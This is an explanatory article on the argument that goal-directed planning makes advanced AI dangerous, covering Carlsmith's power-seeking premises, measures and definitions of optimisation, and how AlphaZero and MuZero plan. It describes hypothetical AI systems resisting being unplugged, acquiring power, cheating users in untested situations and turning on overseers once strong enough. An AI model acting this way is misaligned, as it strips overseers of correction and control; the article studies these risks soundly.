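# Planning and goal-directed optimisation as the source of concern about advanced AI

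## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

According to one long-standing argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an advanced system would be dangerous because of how well it chooses actions that serve its goals. On this view, a system with a goal that differs from what people want, and enough skill in pursuing it, could do great harm even without consciousness or ill will. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical review of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, calls this one the Problem of Power-Seeking because its conclusion is that advanced systems are likely to seek power as a means to their ends.

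Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, stated the position in 2014 in a reply to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the fear of machines taking over belonged to a mythology much like religion. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, reproduced the reply at length. Russell wrote that the main worry was a machine's skill at making "high-quality decisions", not "spooky emergent consciousness". He meant decisions with high expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and a decision's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Russell saw two problems with machines that are good at this. The utility function their designers write may not match human values, which are very hard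 to define. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire resources, because both help it finish whatever task it has.

Even a partial mismatch between the objective and what people want can do serious damage. Russell explained this mathematically. Suppose that a situation has *n* adjustable features and the objective depends on only *k* of them. Whenever the system can gain a little on one of those *k* features by giving up a lot on one of the others, it will do so, and it may continue until the other feature reaches an extreme. If people care about that feature, the system has harmed them while scoring very well on its objective. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He did not claim to have shown that any of this will happen. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a news item from the Centre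 for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports his view that the worry requires only a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal, not proof.

### Origins

The argument goes back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning. He warned that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter published as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008),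 argued against predicting an AI's behaviour by imagining oneself in its place. He argued that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, which lies inside a larger space of optimisation processes. That larger space includes natural selection, which builds intricate machinery without a mind. Steve Omohundro (2008) then argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect themselves, guard their utility functions against change and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation on that paper, he gives the example of a chess-playing robot that will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could then play no more chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked his calling these tendencies "drives", because the word suggests a psychological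 tug. Bostrom pointed out that people file their tax returns for good reasons without having a drive to do so. He recast the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims.

### Basic terms

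Suppose a woman in New York wants to be in San Francisco by Friday evening. Being there by then is her *goal*, the outcome her behaviour aims to bring about. She also has a *world model*, an internal representation of how her surroundings work and how they respond to what she does. From this model she knows that a flight takes about six hours, that the drive takes days, and that if she misses the last plane on Friday she will arrive on Saturday. She uses the model to predict where each option would leave her, compares the results, and decides to buy a ticket, check the departure time, and set an alarm. This series of steps is a *plan*, and choosing it by predicting and comparing consequences is *planning*.

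She is also an *agent*, meaning something that acts to pursue objectives, guided by information about its surroundings. An agent can be made of anything. Omohundro defined an intelligent system similarly, as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and added that he did not care what the goal was or whether the system ran on neural networks or theorem provers.

Suppose that she hands the errand to software. If it misreads her calendar and books the wrong Friday, it has made a mistake in pursuing the right goal. If it books a needlessly expensive fare because it is pursuing commission from the airline, its goal is wrong. The software is then *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues objectives that differ from those its designers or users intended. Better software would fix the first fault but make the second worse, because it would find more ways to collect commission. *Will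 artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines the alignment problem as the problem of making sure that artificial agents want what people want them to want.

A system can acquire a wrong goal from the way developers train it. In *reinforcement learning*, they let the system try actions, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If the reward for a travel assistant is the customer's rating, training favours flattering customers into good ratings as much as arranging good trips. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper in *Science* by some two dozen researchers, makes the general point that the reward usually fails to capture the intended objective in full and the training data never cover every situation the system will meet.

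Developers of a *language model*, by contrast, start by training it to predict human-written text. Writing an itinerary on request does not make the model a planner, because it may only be producing the kind of text that usually follows such a request, with no aim of getting anybody to San Francisco. It becomes more like a planner once developers connect it to tools that let it act on what it writes. Bengio and colleagues note that people quickly adapted OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments.

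### Carlsmith's three properties

Most planners are harmless, chess programs among them, so the argument has to specify which ones are supposed to be dangerous. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, requires three properties together:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, business or military strategy, and persuasion.
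- *Agentic planning*: the system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models are good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people and the environment would bring about.

The argument requires capability because an assistant that tried to keep itself running but could outwit nobody would not be a serious threat, since its owner could delete it. It requires planning because the reasoning "power would help, so acquire power" can only guide a system that chooses actions for their consequences. A program that classifies proteins has no use for that reasoning, even if it does so better than any biologist. The argument also requires strategic awareness, because a planner must understand how power would help it before it can seek power for that reason. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could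 predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it uses that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but fails this test because it models only the game of Go.

One objection to the argument holds for AlphaGo but not for every planner. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. Such a program cannot look for ways to win outside the game, so it cannot resist being switched off. This is correct for AlphaGo and similar programs, and Carlsmith's definition leads to the same conclusion. But Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world and models the effects of its own destruction,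 and the objection does not apply to a planner whose search extends that far. Whether developers will build such planners is a separate question.

Carlsmith used a list instead of the term "human-level AI" because he found the term ambiguous. It can mean a machine that is generally as intelligent as a person, one that can do anything a given person can do (whether an average person or the best), or a degree of automation at which machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply than workers. "Artificial general intelligence" is also ambiguous, because people use it for both the ability to learn new tasks and the ability to perform them. More importantly, an AI system doesn't have to match people at everything to be dangerous. It could be useless at cooking or comforting a child and still be superhuman at breaking into computers, and several narrower systems working together could have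 a capability that none has alone. The drawback of Carlsmith's definition is that it includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He accepted this because he doubted that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for the risk.

### The argument in steps

Carlsmith set out six premises about the years up to 2070. Compressed, they come to four steps:

1. People build and deploy capable planners with strategic awareness, because such systems are useful.
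2. Some of these systems have goals that nobody intended.
3. Planning toward those goals favours gaining and keeping power, since power helps with almost any goal.
4. People fail to stop the systems that seek power, and permanently lose control.

The argument needs every step to hold, so a critic has to refute only one. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied these estimates to get the probability of the whole argument. In April 2021 he put the total at about 5 per cent, which he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. In 2021 he gave about 65 per cent to the first premise, that building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070. This implies roughly 8 per cent for the remaining five premises together if the first holds, so most of his doubt was about what would happen after the technology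 became available.

The case for step 1 is mainly economic. Systems that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labour, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that this could make them enormously valuable. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists technological, financial and political grounds for disputing this step, and Carlsmith also gave several. He noted that translation doesn't need strategic awareness, at least at the level machines had reached in 2021, that specialised systems may serve a factory better than general planners would, and that the danger could deter developers. Later evidence counts against the last objection. By 2024 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that companies had begun to shift their focus to general-purpose systems that act and pursue goals autonomously.

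In step 2, Carlsmith claimed only that giving a system the right goals may be much harder than building a misaligned system that still looks attractive to deploy, not that it is impossible. A travel assistant that visibly cheats its customers will not stay on the market for long, but one that cheats only in situations its testers never tried might. The best reason for optimism is that people choose how to train their machines. Some writers compare humanity to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species, but as Carlsmith observed, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. How much optimism this justifies depends on whether developers can check which goals their training has produced.

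Step 3 separates this argument from ordinary worries about faulty technology, because a power-seeking planner would work against the people trying to control it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to evade the people cleaning it. Lanier doubted that this difference matters. He gave the example of a swarm of cheap assassination drones, which would be dangerous whether terrorists, an AI or a random process guided them, and concluded that society should control the drones. His advice is sound for drones, but the example assumes that the weapon is known in advance. A planner that wants power can look for any means people have left unguarded, so a rule about one device would stop it only if it had no other within reach. Lanier's objection does not address whether planners would want power in the first place, the claim on which critics such as Thorstad have concentrated.

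A system that would gain from taking control may still have no realistic chance of succeeding. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts a case as an attempted takeover only if the AI chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to a takeover, and the paper assumes that the AI sees at least some realistic chance of success. On that account, people can block step 4 without correcting the system's goals, by making an attempt not worth the risk. Carlsmith also expected many AI systems without the three properties to exist alongside the dangerous ones, and thought that those systems might help contain the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a route to the same loss of control that bypasses step 3. Competing companies, governments and armies may cut back on slow and expensive human checks and voluntarily hand decisions to AI systems, in which case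 a system with the wrong goals would not have to plot to gain influence.

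## What optimisation is and how it has been measured

Carlsmith's second property, agentic planning, is one kind of *optimisation*, which is any process that reliably moves a situation into a small set of states that rank highly by some standard. The standard could be the number of nails a factory makes per hour or the number of offspring an animal leaves. A planner optimises by predicting what its actions will do, but other processes optimise without predicting anything.

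### Natural selection

The best-known of these is natural selection. Organisms differ, partly because their genes mutate at random. Some variants leave more offspring than others, and their offspring inherit the traits responsible, so over many generations the variants that reproduce best become common. No part of this process represents a goal or predicts what a mutation will do.

The results can still be extremely improbable. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that when he tells audiences how few arrangements of atoms do anything useful, someone usually replies that creationists argue the same way, saying that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He agrees that it wouldn't, but creationists overlook that selection keeps useful mutations, so small improvements accumulate over billions of years.

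Natural selection is a limited optimiser. In a small population, chance can outweigh a slight advantage. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post on models of evolution, gives the rough condition that selection favours a variant with a fitness advantage *s* only if *s* times the effective population size is at least 1. An advantage of 0.1 per cent therefore needs an effective population of at least about a thousand. Selection can also cycle. If gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, the population keeps changing without improving by any consistent standard. Yudkowsky does not count this as optimisation. He also calls evolution stupid by human standards because it takes so much time and material. He regards intelligence as *efficient* optimisation and considers human engineers far more efficient than an ecosystem of millions of species.

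### Yudkowsky's measure

The same essay proposes a way to measure optimisation, which Yudkowsky develops in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It takes a list of the possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst. One then counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process achieved, divides by the total number of outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the result:

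optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches, giving 1,024 possible settings that are all equally likely if someone flips the switches at random. An engineer ranks the settings by how fast the machine runs, and a tuning program chooses the fourth-fastest. Four settings are at least that good, and 4 out of 1,024 is 1 in 256. Since 256 is 2 to the power of 8, the program has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. The best setting would have scored 10 bits, the 512th would have scored 1, and the worst would have scored 0. Each additional bit halves the share of settings that are at least as good as the one chosen.

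The logarithm keeps the numbers small. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million, and Yudkowsky points out that randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

He also reads a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser was present, because the result would be very surprising without one. One commenter on the essay noticed a gap in this reasoning. If every possible optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The score gives the probability of doing so well by chance, but an observer also needs to know how probable the result would be with an optimiser present.

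### How the baseline and the ranking change the score

The score of 8 bits assumes that all settings are equally likely without the program. If the switches were springy and settled into one of the four best settings half the time on their own, the program's result would score 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accounts for this by replacing the count of outcomes with a default probability, the chance of doing at least as well if the optimiser had not acted.

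This raises the problem of choosing the default. A commenter there gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Counting possible outcomes can give both achievements the same score. A default probability can distinguish them, but someone first has to work out how likely getting a taco is in each place. The commenter thought this was nearly the whole problem of saying what makes a task hard.

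People also judge optimisation against a baseline, often without noticing it. Yudkowsky observes that a solution that looks obvious to a person seems to take no optimisation, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thinks this partly explains why people said AI had made no progress. They were comparing programs with what any person can do easily, and by that standard a program that does far better than chance still looks stupid.

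The score depends just as much on the ranking. If the engineer's neighbour cares only about noise, and the program's setting is the 700th quietest, the same result scores about 0.55 bits by the neighbour's ranking. Someone who chooses the ranking afterwards can give almost anything a high score. For example, any sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits if we suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should suppose a preference only if doing so shortens the whole description of events. Describing a wish for one particular random sequence takes as much information as describing the sequence itself, so supposing the wish doesn't shorten the description.

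A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, an action that guarantees the 9 scores about 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the 10 or the 0 scores about 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is only 5. The action that most people would call worse therefore gets the higher score.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to the review, looked for a measure without this fault. It lists six formal requirements. The score should change smoothly, should not depend on the utility function's arbitrary scale or on its arbitrary zero point, should be zero when expected utility is unchanged, should rise whenever expected utility rises, and should be an average over outcomes. The paper proves that only expected utility, with some choice of scale and zero point, meets all six, so a measure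 that met them would add little to what we already know. Yudkowsky's measure fails three of them. Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging requirement and defining optimisation as the smallest disturbance to the default course of events that would have achieved a result at least as good. A system that causes great disruption for a small gain then gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough.

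Whether those three failures matter depends on what the measure is for. One reader of the sequel objected that getting away with armed robbery might take more optimisation than getting a menial job, even if the robbery paid less. On this view, a measure should reflect how hard a result is to achieve, and Yudkowsky's formula comes closer to that than expected utility does. The reply was that one may want to count only useful optimisation. Difficulty seems more relevant than usefulness to the argument about AI risk, because the worry is that a system could bring about things that people are trying to prevent.

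The formula also leaves out the time and computing power a system uses. A critic pointed out in the comments on *Optimization* that if these are unlimited, trying every possibility is usually the best method. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender replied that the formula already reflects resource limits, because a system that runs out of time or memory before finishing achieves nothing and scores zero. This covers systems that fail to finish, but two systems that both reach the fourth-best setting still get the same score, even if one used a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the score by the resources used, which makes it a measure of intelligence in his sense.

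He did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores outside small, formal problems. He offered the measure as an ideal for cruder estimates to approximate.

### Flint's definition

Yudkowsky's measure starts from a finished result, whereas Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks at how a system behaves when something disturbs it. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of *target configurations* from anywhere in a larger set of starting points, called the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. He counts everything involved as part of the system, so when people build a house, the system includes the builders, the materials and the site. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day.

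A ball in a bowl is an optimising system. The target is the bottom of the bowl, and the basin is every point inside the rim. If someone nudges the ball up the side, it rolls back, but a hard enough push sends it over the rim. The system can correct only for changes to the ball's position and speed, so if someone replaces the ball with a cube, the cube may stay where it is.

The definition also covers a room with a heater and a thermostat set to 20 degrees. The target is a room at about 20 degrees, and the basin is every temperature from which the heater can bring the room to that target. If somebody opens a window for a minute, the room cools, the thermostat switches the heater on, and the temperature recovers. If the window stays open during a blizzard, the heater may be too weak to compensate, and the room leaves the basin. Turning the dial gives the system a new target, which Flint calls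 *retargetability*. The bowl is much harder to retarget because someone would have to reshape it.

A tree's target is the set of all arrangements in which it has reached its full size. This set includes countless branching patterns but is still a tiny fraction of the arrangements the same atoms could form. The tree grows toward the target from a seed or a sapling, and if someone cuts it down at the base, it may sprout a new trunk. The tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Flint argues that even the DNA is not a separate optimiser, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to it in a few cells barely affects the tree's growth.

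Many moving systems fail the test because they have no target to which they return after a disturbance. If someone shifts one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit.

Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. Suppose a robot must get a ball to the bottom of a valley. A barrier would stop a ball rolling under gravity alone, but the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The system with the robot is more robust because it can overcome more kinds of obstacle. It is also more fragile in one respect, since a tiny change to the robot's code could disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the top of a hill.

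The definition's weak point is that Flint doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target set must be to count as "small". The universe drifts toward disorder, but nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered, so Flint decides that it is not an optimising system, or perhaps an extremely weak one. Borderline cases will depend on how one counts configurations, much as Yudkowsky's score depends on the baseline.

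### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), argues that people use "optimisation" for two different things. In *selection*, a process can try out or evaluate many candidates, and only the one it finally chooses matters. In *control*, a process gets only one try in the world, and each action changes which actions are possible next. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets information from its sensors as it flies but can follow only one path. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back until it found the target.

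Natural selection is a selection process. Demski describes it as a repeated filter that rejects some organisms and keeps others. A thermostat is a controller, because it cannot heat the room in several ways and then keep the best result. A gambler choosing between slot machines is a less obvious case. Demski classes her problem as control because she wins or loses real money on every pull, even though she can go back to any machine and so appears to be comparing candidates.

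The distinction helps explain why the baseline causes so much trouble. With selection, the list of candidates is explicit, so it is fairly easy to compare the chosen one with a random pick. The missile has no such list, so to measure its optimisation power, someone has to imagine the other paths it could have taken and decide what an unguided missile would have done.

One system can do both selection and control. A chess program acts as a controller in a real game, where it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection, evaluating many possible moves first. Demski says using selection inside a controller is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. He admits that the two categories are loose, and they may describe two ways of analysing a system better than two kinds of system.

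### The bottle-cap objection

Daniel Filan argues in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) that an optimiser can't be defined by its effects alone. He considers a definition on which a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap, an example he credits to Demski, meets this definition because water stays in a bottle far more reliably with a cap than without one. But the cap is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimising.

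Yudkowsky's formula on its own has the same problem. Water rarely stays in an open bottle that someone keeps knocking over, so a ranking that puts "water inside" first would give the bottle cap a good score. He avoids this by adding that we should describe something as an optimiser only if no simpler description predicts its behaviour equally well, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap. Filan accepts that this rules out the cap, but he is uneasy about the condition because he wants a definition that programmers could use to check whether their code contains an optimiser. Someone who has the code can always predict the program mechanically, so under Yudkowsky's condition a program might stop counting as an optimiser just because somebody understood it.

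Filan's second example avoids the simplicity condition. His liver is complicated, and without it he would die and earn no money, yet it would be absurd to say that it is optimising his bank balance. He later gave an example of the opposite mistake in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go well while the master Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he falters. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so a definition based on effects implies that he isn't optimising for a win, although he is choosing every move to win.

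Under Flint's definition, the bottle with its cap is not an optimising system. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and the cap does not bring back a drop that gets out. Flint's answer about the liver is less satisfying to someone who wants to check a particular component. The person and the economy together form an optimising system, and Flint thinks that asking whether the liver is the optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

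Others define optimisers by what happens inside them. The paper on learned optimisers that Demski was responding to counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented within it. This excludes bottle caps, but Demski points out that it also excludes plants, which pursue complicated ends in complicated surroundings without appearing to search. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition based on a system's internal workings that avoided his counterexamples.

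### Optimisation without foresight

All of these accounts leave out the ability to predict a threat and act before it arrives, which is essential to the argument about power-seeking. That argument therefore does not have to wait for a perfect definition of optimisation. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He is right that optimisation can do harm without a mind. Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug can kill people without intending to. But they become resistant only after the drug has begun to kill the susceptible ones. They cannot predict the drug while a laboratory is still developing it, or sabotage the research.

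A thermostat is equally unable to prevent someone from unplugging it, even though the room will then drift away from the target temperature. It corrects many disturbances by responding to the present temperature, but it has no model that predicts the room will get cold if it is unplugged. A tree also withstands many disturbances without anticipating them. It can regrow after someone cuts it down, but it does nothing to stop a person approaching with an axe.

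Carlsmith's requirements of planning and strategic awareness add *foresight*, the ability to represent the consequences of an action before taking it. Yudkowsky's measure does not detect foresight, because an 8-bit result scores the same whether the process foresaw it or found it by chance after many failures. Flint's definition doesn't require foresight either. In a related argument about AI, Demski concludes that a powerful controller with no search inside it might be badly misaligned, but would not plan to behave well at first and then turn on the people in charge of it once it was strong enough.

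## How a planner chooses its actions

A planner has foresight because it tries out actions in a model before it takes any of them in the world. Suppose a navigation program has to get a driver across town to a meeting. Its work has five parts:

1. A world model predicts what each course of action would lead to. If the traffic is uncertain, the model predicts several possible outcomes and gives each a probability.
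2. A search proposes courses of action for the model to predict, in this case routes through the town.
3. An evaluation scores the predicted outcomes by how well they meet the goal.
4. The program carries out the course of action with the best score, or only its first step.
5. The program observes what has happened and revises the rest of the plan.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020), a survey of methods that combine planning with learning, defines a model as something that lets a program return to the same situation and try again. The navigation program can simulate both routes in its model and compare them, while a driver on the road has to continue from wherever the last turn led.

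The usual way to write the whole procedure is that the program chooses the plan *p* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*p*) = Σ P(*o* | *p*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. The world model gives P(*o* | *p*), the probability of outcome *o* if the program follows plan *p*. The goal gives U(*o*), the utility of that outcome. The search determines which plans get a score.

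### Two routes to a meeting

Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes with probability 0.7, and 60 minutes with probability 0.3 because of a jam on the bridge. Route B's average time is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 minutes.

If the goal is the lowest average time, the utility of a trip is minus its length in minutes. Route A then has an expected utility of −30 and route B of −32, so the program chooses A. But suppose the meeting starts in 25 minutes and nobody can enter late. A trip now has a utility of 1 if it takes 25 minutes or less, and 0 otherwise. Route A has an expected utility of 0 because it always gets the driver there late, while route B has an expected utility of 0.7. The program therefore chooses B, even though B is slower on average.

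The two cases use the same model and search, and differ only in the goal. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) makes a similar point about people. It conjectures that someone who is good at the video game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no practice. The paper argues that this is hard to explain unless the player can combine one model of the game with any new way of scoring the results.

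An error in the model can produce a bad choice even when the goal is right. Suppose the program's goal is the lowest average time, but it estimates the probability of a jam as 0.1 when it is really 0.3. It then predicts an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes for route B and chooses it, although the true average is 32. Some errors don't change the choice. The predicted average for B is 20 + 40*q* minutes, where *q* is the estimated probability of a jam, so the program chooses correctly as long as *q* is above 0.25. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.4 are equally far from the true probability, but only 0.2 leads the program to choose the slower route.

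Someone who sees only that the program took route B can't tell whether its model is faulty or its goal is to arrive within 25 minutes. The right fix depends on the cause, because better traffic data would lead a program with a faulty model to choose route A, but one with the 25-minute goal would still choose B.

Errors also build up over longer plans, because each prediction starts from the one before. If each one-step prediction independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, all ten steps of a ten-step prediction are right only about 60 per cent of the time. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn such models, treats this "model bias" as the systems' characteristic weakness.

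Revising the plan along the way limits the damage and can also make better plans possible. Suppose the two routes share their first few minutes, and a traffic report arrives before they divide. The program can now plan to take B if the bridge is clear and A if it is not. The average time falls to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23 minutes, less than for either route chosen in advance. A rule like this, which gives an action for each situation that may arise, is called a *policy*.

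### The cost of search

With two routes, the program can score every plan, but most problems have far too many plans for that. With 30 options at each step, there are 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 plans of four steps and about 656 billion plans of eight. A program that checked 80,000 plans a second would take about ten seconds to check the four-step plans and about three months to check the eight-step plans.

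A planner can reduce this computation by looking only a few steps ahead and estimating how good the resulting situations are. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a simple version, which tries every action down to a fixed depth and then uses stored values to estimate the reward still to come. A planner can also focus its search on the more promising actions. Traditional chess programs do both, using rules from human experts to judge positions and decide which lines of play to skip.

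*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its model is the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied, so it can always compute the position that a sequence of moves would produce. A neural network, trained on games the program played against itself, takes a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each move, which guides the search toward promising moves. The other is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

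To choose a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation starts from the current position and favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's result, and this estimate goes into the average score of every move that led to that position. In a match, the program plays the move that its simulations chose most often.

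The search also trains the network. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual game results. The improved network made the next searches better, and their results improved the network again.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading traditional program, examined about 70 million. AlphaZero still lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues attribute this to its neural network, which concentrated the search on the most promising lines of play.

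They also suggest that the way AlphaZero combines its estimates helps it cope with errors. Traditional programs assume that each player will choose the best available move, so the score of a line of play can depend on the estimate for a single position. If that estimate is much too high, the program may choose moves that lead to that position. AlphaZero averages the estimates for many positions, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. Outside chess too, a planner that compares thousands of options and takes the one with the highest score is likely to pick one that its model or evaluation overrates.

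A planner's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it takes consequences into account, which is different from the depth of its search. AlphaZero may search only a limited number of moves ahead, but it estimates the game's final result, so its horizon is the whole game. In reinforcement learning, designers often set the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one with a factor of 0.9, and about 90 per cent with a factor of 0.99.

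### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero needs a perfect model, which is rarely available outside games. DeepMind's later program MuZero learns its own model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected parts. The first turns observations, such as a board or a video-game screen, into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and gives move probabilities and an estimate of future reward, much as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero searches by applying these parts repeatedly, then takes one action, observes the result and searches again.

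MuZero's training requires only that its internal state lead to good predictions of rewards, values and moves. The state does not have to picture the board, and it can leave out screen details that do not affect the score. A world model can therefore be good enough for planning without describing the world in a way that a person would recognise.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules. In Go, its learned model did as well as a perfect model of the game, even when MuZero searched for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In 42 of 57 Atari games, MuZero also beat the best earlier program that used no model.

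Planning during play helped much less in the Atari games than in Go. Performance improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this might be because MuZero's model was less accurate for Atari. But search seems to have been valuable during training. When they replaced MuZero's training method with one that used no search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

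A planner can be superhuman in the situations its model covers and still be useless outside them. DeepMind used the same general method for each game but trained a separate AlphaZero network for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

### Planning and habit

A system can also act well without looking ahead. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains that in *model-free* reinforcement learning, a system gives each action a value based on the rewards that followed it in the past. It then picks the action with the highest value, so its behaviour resembles a habit.

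Suppose a second navigation program stores only a typical time for each route and always picks the route with the lower time. After every trip, it moves the stored time for that route a tenth of the way toward the time the trip took. The stored times are 30 minutes for A and 24 for B when roadworks begin on the bridge, after which B takes 60 minutes every day. The first slow trip raises the stored time for B to 27.6 minutes, so the program chooses B again. The second raises it to 30.84, so the program switches to A. A planner that received a traffic bulletin about the roadworks could switch before the first slow trip. The habit-based program may also stay on A long after the roadworks end, because it updates the stored time for a route only after taking it.

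A new goal causes similar trouble for the program that stores averages. If the driver now needs to arrive within 25 minutes, the planner can rescore the same predictions. The other program has to gather new experience, because its averages don't show how often each route takes less than 25 minutes.

Habits have advantages too. Looking up a stored value takes very little computation and avoids the errors that build up over a long chain of predictions. Habits are often better for decisions that come up every day and rarely change.

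Many systems combine planning and learning. Moerland and colleagues distinguish a planner, which works out an answer for the present situation and then discards it, from a learner, which stores an answer for every situation. AlphaZero does both, because it searches before each move and its network stores move probabilities learned from earlier searches. In the Atari tests, MuZero still played well with only one simulation, which meant choosing actions from the network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

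Good play in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that a system is planning at that moment. Responding sensibly to a change before experiencing the results, as the planner does with the traffic bulletin, is stronger evidence. Even this isn't conclusive, because a habit learned from many earlier bulletins could produce the same response.

### What counts as agentic planning

Carlsmith's agentic planning covers much more than programs with a search procedure like AlphaZero's. Carlsmith gives two conditions:

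- (a) The system uses a model of the world that represents how its actions cause outcomes.
- (b) It uses that model to select actions that lead to outcomes which rate highly by some set of criteria.

People sometimes dispute whether even humans do this. Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to (a) and (b) to justify predicting its behaviour on that basis. A driver who hears about the roadworks and takes route A probably doesn't multiply any probabilities, but anyone who knows that she wants to save time and that she has heard the bulletin can predict her route.

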